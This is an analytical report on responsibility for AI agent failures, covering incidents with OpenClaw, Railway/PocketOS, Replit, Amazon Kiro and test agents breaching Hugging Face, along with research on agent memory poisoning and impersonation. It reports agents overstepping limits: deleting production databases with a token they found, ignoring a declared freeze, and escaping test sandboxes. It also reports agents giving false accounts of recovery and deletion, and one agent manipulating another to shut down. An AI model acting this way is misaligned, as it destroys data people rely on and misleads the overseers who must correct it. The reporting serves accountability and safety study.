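In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. About 62% of users had also at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. According to The Decoder's report on a February Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

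A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says 99% approval is probably a sign of rubber-stamping, but whether it is depends on how many of the requests should have been refused.

An experiment by Anthropic avoids this difficulty. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product,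 an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline is what one would expect if people tire of being asked.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the position of such an approver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Somebody who approves the fiftieth command of the afternoon is in a similar position if the company can later cite that approval.

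Yet some approvals are informed, and these should count. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which makes invoicing software, tells ITPro that employees who face a long queue with little explanation will click through it and end up taking the blame. But she also says that an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision "they are genuinely able to make". Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The 39% shows that many users exercise judgment when they have a whole proposal to consider, though it does not measure their vigilance about danger, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

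It seems fair to hold an approver responsible when the screen showed her what would happen and she had a real chance to refuse. If Yue had approved a readable list of 300 messages and lost one she wanted, the mistake would have been largely hers. If she had approved a line of code containing a search pattern, the people who designed the approval prompt would have shared the blame.

When an automated reviewer lets a deletion through, the user has not approved that deletion, although she may have chosen to rely on the reviewer. The company that built the reviewer decided in advance what it should let pass. Anthropic found that an early version of its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A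 company whose reviewer makes this mistake can hardly blame the user for the result.

### The user, the maintainers and the model developer

Yue approved nothing, so she wasn't a crumple zone in the way a tired approver is. She had almost no control over the agent for three minutes, but she had a great deal in the weeks before. She connected it to her main mailbox with permission to delete, and the only restriction was an instruction in the chat. She could easily have prevented the loss by giving the agent read-only access, and she bore the loss herself. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that the weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

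One serious argument against compensating Yue is that she accepted the risk as an expert. An alignment director knows that models sometimes disobey, she chose to run free software on her own mail, and she put little at risk that belonged to anyone else. Many legal systems limit claims by people who knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to a danger, but it generally matters which danger they knew about. Knowing that agents make mistakes doesn't mean Yue knew that her instruction could vanish halfway through a task, or that "STOP OPENCLAW" would not stop the agent. TechBriefly reports that Meta had banned its employees from using the software earlier that month, but because of security concerns, not these failures.

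The documentation did describe compaction, so Yue could have found out that the software summarised older messages. She would then have had to realise that the summary might leave out a safety instruction, though an expert is better placed than most to do so. Her trial was a sensible precaution, even if it gave her false confidence. Whatever risk Yue accepted for herself, she could not accept it for the next user, who may install the same software without having heard of compaction.

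The maintainers are more clearly at fault for the stop command than for the deletion. People in a hurry predictably write more than one word, and nobody should have to study a list before they can stop an agent. The maintainers repaired this quickly after the incident, which shows they could easily have fixed it beforehand. Keeping a short standing rule from disappearing from a summary is harder, and the studies that measured this problem in detail came out after the incident.

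The maintainers gave the software away, which counts against making them pay. OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties and lets anyone inspect and change the code. EU product law also exempts some open-source software. By June 2026 the project had 2,485 contributors, according to the Openclaw Newsletter, and most of them presumably never worked on the stop command. It would be unreasonable to hold someone who corrected a translation responsible for the loss of Yue's email.

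A much smaller group sets the defaults and approves the releases, and its members are not simply hobbyists. The project had 112 sponsors, and OpenAI had hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, on 14 February and promised to keep supporting it within a foundation. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger describes maintainers from several companies. A project with such backing can reasonably be expected to test its stop command with people who are panicking. The maintainers are already more transparent than many commercial firms, because anyone can read in the code history what they changed and when.

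The model developer's share of responsibility is the hardest to judge, partly because the press accounts do not name the model. The model may have contributed both as the agent and as the writer of the summary, since OpenClaw currently has the session's own model write the summary by default. Chen found that the choice of summariser could matter more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model. But the scaffolding provides the instructions for writing the summary, so a bad summary is not the model developer's fault alone.

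Wibowo and Polyzos argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2026) that model providers and agent builders share responsibility for safety, and that builders should add safeguards outside the model to catch its failures. A model developer cannot know one user's rule about one mailbox, but it can train a model to ask before any mass deletion, which would help even after the rule was lost. In the restaged inbox, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule.

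The developer would bear more responsibility if the model received Yue's three messages and carried on anyway. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent during a run now reaches the model at its next step by default. If the February version instead queued her messages until the run ended, the model had no chance to obey them, and the fault lay in the scaffolding. The trajectory from her Mac mini would show which happened.

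## Agents with lasting memory: the Agents of Chaos study and later experiments

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mail had probably lost an instruction. Lasting memory can cause the opposite problem, in which the software keeps a remark from one conversation and the agent acts on it weeks later toward people who had no part in that conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents with such memory misbehave.

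### Six agents on a chat server

The team, led from Northeastern University, set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software Yue had used. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and ran around the clock. The agents could post on the chat service Discord, handle e-mail and run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions, but anyone on the Discord server could talk to it.

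The agents stored their memory in ordinary text files. One held lasting facts and preferences, and others were daily logs. The agent could search all of these with a tool, and before each compaction the software prompted it to save anything important. Other files held the agent's operating instructions, its personality and a profile of its owner, and the software loaded these at every turn. The agent could rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions. A stranger who persuaded an agent to edit them could therefore change the text that governed its later conversations with its owner.

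One participant came close to doing that with Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else. The participant proposed writing a "constitution" for the chat server together. The document was on an outside website where the participant could edit it, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The participant later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative e-mail that tried to get it to shut down. The participant also added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira. Ash also shared the link with a second agent without being prompted.

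The entry in Ash's memory was only a link, and it never changed, so an owner who checked the memory file after each new holiday would have seen nothing new. If the software had saved a fixed copy of the text once the owner had read it, the later additions would not have reached the agent, but legitimate amendments would also have had to wait for the owner to read them.

In another case, Ash's suspicion of an impostor did not carry over to a new channel. A participant changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where Ash had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the permanent account ID was still the same and refused again. The participant then opened a new private channel, where Ash did not have the earlier exchange in its context and accepted the name. It followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its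 own name and give the impostor administrative access. The team suggests putting the owner's account ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such a stable ID. Neither more memory nor less would have solved both this problem and the earlier one, in which Ash kept a link it should have questioned.

### What the team concluded, and what it could not show

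Shapira and colleagues use a third case to discuss responsibility, in which Ash wiped its own e-mail setup to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it. They list five parties who might be to blame, without choosing between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the model developer. They conclude that responsibility under current designs is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", and that meaningful accountability would need foundations that these agents lack, such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication. In the meantime, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and which failures it would not prevent.

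The cases do not fully support the conclusion. In the constitution case, the participant deliberately planted the rules, the owner had given Ash the power to remove members, and OpenClaw let an outsider's document into memory without the owner's approval. It is hard to say how much each of these decisions contributed, but all three can be identified.

The study also doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the team was looking for single counterexamples and did not record every failed attempt. Several participants tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the agents withstood other attacks, including more than a dozen variations on fake system commands. The participants were experts trying to cause failures, and the agents had far more access than a cautious firm would allow. The study had no comparison group of agents without memory or with narrower permissions,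 so it doesn't show how much of the harm was due to memory.

### From a customer's remark to company policy

An agent's memory can cause mistakes even without an attacker. Suppose a customer of the lamp shop writes about a cracked lamp and adds, "Last year your colleague said I needn't send broken lamps back." This may well be true. A clerk once made an exception because the postage would have cost more than the lamp.

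After the agent answers the e-mail, the software prompts the model to note anything useful for later. The model writes, "Broken lamps: customer need not return them." The note leaves out who made the claim and that the exception concerned one cheap lamp. The software saves it among the shop's general notes. Two months later, another customer reports a broken lamp worth £300. The software searches for notes about broken lamps, finds this one and puts it into the context next to the real returns policy. The model mistakes the note for part of that policy, so the agent refunds £300 and never asks for the lamp.

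Each step has a good reason, since notes should be short, a search should find related entries, and notes are useless if the agent ignores them. Most of the damage happens when the model writes the note, because the agent that reads it later cannot recover the missing source. The customer's remark contained neither a lie nor a hidden command, so a filter for either would have let it through.

Attackers can use the same route. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, describes how text from untrusted web pages and documents can enter memory, stay there unnoticed and influence the agent long afterwards.

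### How often the source disappears

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss, which they call "authority collapse", in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They took 50 records of customer-service conversations and made seven pairs of conversations from each, 350 pairs in all. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. The user stated the claim directly in one conversation, while in the other it came only from another source, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never endorsed it. For example, an agent may update a user's profile to say she lives in Seattle if she said so herself, but not if only a stranger did.

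Seven models then turned the conversations into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some memories gave unendorsed claims more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of these claims. On average, the memories omitted the unendorsed claim in 74.0% of cases, kept its limits in 8.2% and gave it too much authority in 17.8%. So when such a claim was saved, it lost its limits about two times in three. Another model classified the memories, so some classifications may be wrong.

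The researchers also tested how agents use such notes by giving the models a note directly, along with a task that required the information in it. When the note carried no sign of its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%. The two rates were unlikely to differ much, because nothing in the notes showed which actions were forbidden.

| What the model received | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
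|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Same note with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Note whose wording names the source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, plus a correct label of its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that names the source, plus the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models more timid without making them more discerning. The label worked much better than the wording alone.

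The researchers supplied the notes that produced the 50.3% figure, so it is not an estimate of how often a real product would go wrong. When a complete system wrote and retrieved its own notes, it took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). When a model labelled the notes automatically, the count fell to zero, and the system completed 140 permitted tasks instead of 139. On the 70 cases set aside for the final test, the count fell from 10 to zero, though the true rate could still be about 4%.

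A shop could not copy the labels unchanged, because the experiment treats whatever the user states directly as authorised. In a shop's chat window the user is the customer, so her remark about returns would receive full authority. Zhan and colleagues stress that authority depends on the use case and that each deployer needs its own policy. A customer can authorise a change to her delivery address but not to the returns policy, and somebody at the shop or the software firm has to write that rule.

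### False and outdated notes

A note from a known source can still be false. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added false statements to an established memory benchmark. Content screening caught none of 360 such statements, because they contained no suspicious commands and the software cannot tell a false sentence from a true one without something to check it against. The paper also tested ranking memories from untrusted sources lower, but found no usable setting for the penalty. This result is compatible with the success of the labels, because ranking affects which notes the agent reads, while a label limits what it may do with them.

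Other notes start out true but become outdated. *STALE* (2026) tested how models handle such memories, using 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions in which later information implicitly contradicted an earlier memory. Even when models recognised that a memory was outdated, they did not always act on the new information, and they often went along with questions based on the old information.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which agents had to use stored information to complete tasks. In the hardest group, one memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Recall tests may therefore overstate the benefit of memory. Outdated entries caused statistically significant harm in only one system, though such a small pilot could easily miss harm in the others.

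### The designer's choices and what they cost

The safest rule is that only the owner can add notes to the agent's memory, but the lamp shop's agent would then not record that a customer prefers e-mail to phone calls, or that she has reported the same cracked shade three times. A compromise is to let a customer's messages create notes about that customer but never general ones. Some limit is also necessary for practical reasons. When a non-owner in *Agents of Chaos* asked two agents to remember all of their conversations, each started a file that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner.

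Recording the source requires the least, mainly some storage and the work of deciding what each source may authorise. But a crude rule can remove most of the benefit. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation, forbidden and permitted actions both fell to 5.1%. Even a good rule would delay the use of some true information, such as a real exception from a clerk, until somebody confirmed it.

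Expiry dates don't reliably separate harmful memories from useful ones. A 90-day limit would not have removed the note about broken lamps in time, since it caused harm after two months, while a 30-day limit might erase the record of the cracked shades. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking how memories depend on each other, so that new evidence against one also casts doubt on those that depend on it, while the software keeps the history. This preserves more useful information but requires a reliable record of the dependencies.

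Users who can see and delete an agent's notes can correct errors that nobody else would notice. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* warns that people whose agents connect to many services often cannot review, edit or revoke what the agents have stored. According to research that Lin cites, users also misunderstand what each kind of memory in these products stores and reuses, so a delete button might do less than they expect. When a participant in *Agents of Chaos* complained that Ash had named them in a public post, Ash removed the names from its memory files and told them that the record was gone, but a second participant soon discovered that the conversation was still in Ash's current context. Copies can also survive in memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes a false entry that persists from new entries that an agent bases on it, and deleting the original does not remove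 the new ones.

The shop also has reasons to limit this control. A customer with full access to her file could erase the record of her last five refunds or find another customer's details there. The shop could let customers see and correct notes about their preferences while keeping its payment records separate.

If the shop kept separate notes for each customer, the remark about broken lamps would not have affected the second customer, but the agent would also fail to learn that a whole batch of lamps has weak shades. Shapira and colleagues saw sharing between agents both help and cause harm. One agent refused a participant's request to move a file, while another complied. After both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the first warned the second, which replied that it would stop complying with such requests. But Ash spread the link to its constitution in much the same way.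 OpenClaw loads the file of lasting memories only in private conversations. This helps protect the owner's details in group chats, but it also leaves the agent without the owner's preferences there.

### Who answers for a stored error

If the customer had invented the story about returns, she would deserve blame, and the shop might have a claim against her. If she told the truth about one lamp, she did nothing wrong. She could hardly have known that the software would turn her remark into a general note or apply that note to somebody else's £300 lamp. Either way, the shop bears the loss, although the software firm decided that a customer's statement could become a general note.

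The shop's share of the blame depends on what it could see and change. If it switched on shared notes despite a clear warning, it took an avoidable risk. Having a page that lists new notes for review is a weaker reason to blame the shop, because a clerk who has to check 200 notes a day will probably tire of it as quickly as the testers tired of Claude Code's permission prompts.

When the agent drops the source or makes up the note, no outsider is to blame. Zhan and colleagues place the main vulnerability in the underlying model, and the results did differ by model. Of the unendorsed claims that reached memory, 46% gained false authority with GPT-5.5 and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the instructions also mattered. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, it gained false authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve who made the claim, how uncertain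 it was and any endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%. The system provider usually writes these instructions, so a provider that leaves them out has skipped a simple precaution. Now that these results are public, it would also struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The remaining 9.9% is more attributable to the models, but even in those cases the provider could require approval for any refund without a return.

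All of this assumes that someone can trace the note to its source. If the software saved only the final sentence, the shop cannot tell whether a customer lied, a clerk made an exception or the model made it up. In that case, the provider chose not to keep a record of the source, and it would be unfair to let the provider benefit from the resulting doubt, whether or not a court would call this a product defect.

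## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026: one key and four companies

A false note does harm only when an agent acts on it, and how much harm the agent can do depends on the keys it can reach. On 24 April 2026, an agent used a key to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Four companies played a part. PocketOS was using the agent, Cursor had built it, and Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database and carried out the deletion.

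Most of the public account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the following day. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a Railway token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume turned out to hold the production data, meaning the live records, and the backups attached to it were deleted too. Crane says all this took nine seconds.

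Railway replied in a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms the request, the token's wide access and the immediate deletion, all of which Railway could check in its own systems. Only Crane's account supports the staging task, the mismatch and the token's original purpose. Crane also published the agent's explanation, which described a guess that the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's later account of itself is weak evidence of why it acted.

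### Thirty minutes or two days

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

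Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, writes that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, though it came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday.

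The recovery also changes how to read Crane's post. He wrote it when he believed the data was probably gone, and some of his claims about Railway's design need correcting.

### What the key could open

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, under which a key should allow only what its task requires. Abdelwahab lists four ways to get access to Railway's API. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind, which reaches everything in every workspace the user belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. OAuth lets an outside application act for a user with specific permissions the user has granted.

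Crane claimed that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments, if Abdelwahab's list is accurate, but he may have been right about operations. The three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that can change a domain but can't delete a volume.

Abdelwahab also writes that "the right scope existed", but that scope might not have prevented the deletion. Companies mostly attach custom domains to their live services, so PocketOS probably needed a token that covered production. If a project token for production could also delete volumes, the agent could have sent the same request with it. A token limited to domains would have prevented the loss, but only Railway could have offered one. That would have taken a lot of work, because its engineers would have had to assign permissions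 to every API command without breaking scripts that rely on broader tokens.

A warning on the page where users create tokens would have taken far less work. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. But a warning only helps people who read it, and someone setting up a domain may not be thinking about databases.

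PocketOS could have separated testing from production more firmly. It had a staging environment, but an agent working there could reach a key that also opened production. Separate workspaces would not have helped, because an account token covers all of them. PocketOS would have needed a second Railway account for staging and a machine for the agent with no production keys on it. Setting this up might have taken a day or two, and somebody would have had to keep the two accounts in sync afterwards. Deleting the domain token after each use would have taken minutes and also prevented this loss, if somebody remembered to do it every time.

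### What Railway could have done with the request

Railway's API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts have long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command. A script that creates a test database every night and removes it in the morning can't wait for a person to approve the deletion.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the name of the volume, among other options, but an agent could do that too. A text message to the owner's phone probably would have saved the database, provided it made clear that the live database would be deleted. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a developer who expected some cleanup in staging might well have approved the deletion of "3d2c42fb". Railway would therefore have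 had to name the service and the environment in the message. It could have let most scripts run without interruption by requiring confirmation only for production volumes.

With delayed deletion, the service schedules a volume for destruction and keeps the data until then, so the customer can change her mind. This works even if nobody is paying attention when the deletion is requested. Railway already waited 48 hours when customers deleted a volume through its dashboard, the website where they manage their services. Abdelwahab had described the software behind this in an earlier post, and it delayed deletion by default. But the agent's API request bypassed the delay.

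Since Crane noticed the loss within minutes, a 48-hour delay would have reduced it to a short outage. Railway added the delay to the API within four days of the incident. It requires two days of extra storage and causes some inconvenience for customers who need to erase data at once. Of the changes that would have been enough on their own, this one probably gave the most protection relative to its drawbacks, because it covered every Railway customer.

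Could Railway have been expected to make the change earlier? In its defence, an engineer who writes a deletion command into a script usually means it, while someone clicking through a dashboard is more likely to delete something by mistake. Abdelwahab says that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API. But Crane points out that Railway had promoted its server for connecting agents the day before the deletion. By then it should have expected some callers to send destructive commands that no person had intended, even if it couldn't have predicted a search for a domain token.

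The delay protects only against deletion of the whole volume. An agent with the database password can still empty the tables with ordinary database commands. To recover from that, a customer needs to be able to restore an earlier state of the database. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that restores a database to a chosen moment. It puts the restored version in a separate service, so a mistaken restoration doesn't overwrite the original.

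### Backups that the same key can delete

Crane wrote most angrily about the backups. He said that Railway stored a volume's backups on the same volume, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such a backup helps if somebody overwrites a table by mistake, but not if the volume itself is deleted.

Abdelwahab gives a different account. He writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up backups, and that the agent's request only made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. It is unclear from the public statements which copy Railway restored. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

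PocketOS was lucky that these copies existed, but a customer can't rely on a backup she doesn't know about and can't restore herself. If Crane's account is right, Railway's own staff went more than a day without knowing whether they could use the copies.

An independent backup is a copy that cannot be deleted with the key to the original. PocketOS could have scheduled a nightly copy of the database to another provider, using a key that can add files but not remove them. For a small company, this probably means a few hours of work and a modest monthly bill. The system would still have gone down on Friday, but PocketOS could have restored it with at most a day of bookings missing instead of three months.

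Keeping a backup with a different provider matters even if the first one keeps several copies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud without a copy elsewhere. Google's copies in other regions didn't help. The newsletter republished the piece after Google blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline. A PocketOS backup at Railway would have been of little use that day.

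### Cursor's guardrails and Anthropic's model

Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protection it did not deliver. He quotes its documentation, which says guardrails "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. He also lists earlier failures, including one from December 2025 in which an agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything, then ran more commands, and a Cursor employee admitted a critical bug.

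A company that sells a safeguard should expect customers to rely on it. But Crane doesn't say whether his team had set the agent to ask before it ran commands. Cursor bears much of the blame if that approval step was on and the request went through anyway, but its advertising matters less if somebody at PocketOS had turned the step off to save time.

Even a working gate would have had trouble with this request, because the agent sent it with curl, an ordinary program for exchanging data over the internet, and only the text inside the request showed that it would delete something. A filter for the word "delete" would have caught it but would miss many other destructive commands. A gate that stopped every use of curl would tire its users, as Claude Code's permission prompts did. Cursor or PocketOS could also have confined the agent to the files it needed, which would have worked if the token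 was stored elsewhere. But a file "unrelated to the task" may still have been in the same project folder.

Crane writes that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, failed at the same time. But both were text in the context of one model, so whatever led the model to ignore one could easily lead it to ignore the other. The rule the agent quoted afterwards was also narrower than Crane's charge implies. It banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A careful engineer would still have understood that the same caution applied. Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

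He had also paid for what he calls the most capable model in the industry, so the usual advice to buy a better model wouldn't have helped. As in Yue's case, the model developer could have helped only through general training, here by teaching the model not to use credentials that nobody gave it for the task. Such training is expensive and can only make the problem rarer. The agent's behavior also fits the earlier benchmark result that models choose an overly powerful tool more often after a temporary failure.

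When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Leib writes that ABC News had asked both for comment. Of the two vendors Crane blamed, only Railway had publicly explained its actions by then. Much of the evidence against Railway came from that explanation.

### "Didn't give it access, it found it"

Other people blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's user forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said readers should be fine unless they kept a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Someone in the thread also wished for keys with narrower scopes.

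Crane answered, according to Information Age, "Didn’t give it access, it found it". That fairly describes what he intended, since he gave the agent a task in staging and had put the token somewhere else for another purpose. But coding agents routinely search through files and can use what they find. By April 2026 a software company could be expected to know that letting an agent run on a developer's machine in practice gives the agent every usable key it can read there.

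The more serious criticism of PocketOS is that it had no recent independent backup. It may have misunderstood the token because of Railway's design, but it needed no special knowledge of Railway or of agents to see that a three-month-old copy was too old for a business that takes bookings every day. A disgruntled employee or a thief with the same token could have caused the same loss.

None of this excuses Railway. A good backup at PocketOS would have protected one company's data, while a delay in the API protects other customers who have made the same mistake without knowing it. PocketOS was still responsible for looking after records that other businesses depended on, despite Railway's omission. Those businesses had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway, and they lost a Saturday's work. PocketOS owed them an explanation whatever its suppliers had done. Whether it could recover any money from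 those suppliers depends largely on its contracts.

Accounts of the incident put different facts first. In his opening, Crane blames Cursor, Railway and an industry that markets safety faster than it builds it, and he mentions his own backup only as a detail of the damage. Cooper told ABC News about a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, so his account starts with the customer. He also called the route that lacked the delay a "legacy endpoint", which suggests a leftover, although Abdelwahab says customers' scripts still rely on the API. Leib's report mistakenly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and attributes Railway's new safeguards to Cursor. A reader would think that one company had supplied both the agent and the database, and might judge it more harshly than either company deserves.

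### Replit accepts the fault

In July 2025 one company did supply both. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

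The warnings were only text, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. Development and production also shared a single database, so any experiment ran on live data. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reports that he tried anyway and got the data back. If a user believes an agent's wrong advice about recovery, a reversible mistake can become permanent.

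Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began to separate development from production databases automatically, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot make changes. TechTarget reports that Masad traced one fault to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation, which may explain its false advice about recovery.

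The separation alone would have prevented this loss, and Replit was the obvious party to provide it. Its engineers started work on it over a weekend, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the feature was first in a test phase and would take some weeks to reach everyone. By 2026, Replit promised in its documentation that published applications would have their own production database, though users still have to switch this on for some older databases. SaaStr also doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze, since it works only while the user stays in it.

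SaaStr accepted a little of the blame, writing "Our fault?" and admitting that it had never imagined a shared database. Replit could not easily blame SaaStr, because it had supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them, and it sold the product to people who cannot program. In the PocketOS case, a different company had made each of these choices, so each could blame another.

### Amazon blames the settings

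Even when one company controls every part of the system, it doesn't always accept that its agent was at fault. In December 2025, an outage affected an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, in its summary of the report, wrote that the outage lasted 13 hours.

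Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and brought no customer inquiries. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it asks before acting.

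Employees who spoke to the Financial Times had a different emphasis. According to the newspaper's article, reproduced on a forum as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. One senior employee told the paper that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the resulting outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second such event affected its cloud business.

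According to both accounts, the engineer's access was too broad. Narrower access would probably have prevented the outage, but the agent's choice still matters. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made this one. To judge Kiro, we need to know how often a competent engineer with the same access would have deleted the whole environment to solve the same problem. Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" doesn't address this.

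The "user" in Amazon's statement was an Amazon engineer, so Amazon was accepting that its own staff and settings were at fault while defending a product it sells to others. Amazon would have told an outside customer with the same settings that the mistake was hers. In line with its diagnosis, Amazon announced that it now requires a second engineer to review access to production. This should catch mistakes by both people and agents, but it does not reduce Kiro's tendency to delete environments.

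## The 2026 test-environment breaches: when developers set the boundary themselves

In the cases so far, someone was using a finished agent for an ordinary task. AI companies also test agents before customers use them, to find out what a new model can do. In 2026, several of these agents broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to the tests. A company that tests its own agent has trained the model, written the scaffolding and chosen the task, so it can't blame a careless customer.

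Most of the tests measured hacking skill. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a practice computer and bring back a hidden piece of data called the flag. The company switches off many of the protections that customers get, because they would hide what the model can do. Only the operational boundary then keeps the agent away from real systems. At Anthropic and Google, which used a contractor's test environment, people believed this boundary was closed when it was open. At OpenAI, the boundary was in place, but the agents broke through it.

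### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access. It could install software only through an internal package service, which OpenAI hosted using a product from the company JFrog. The agents shared this service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

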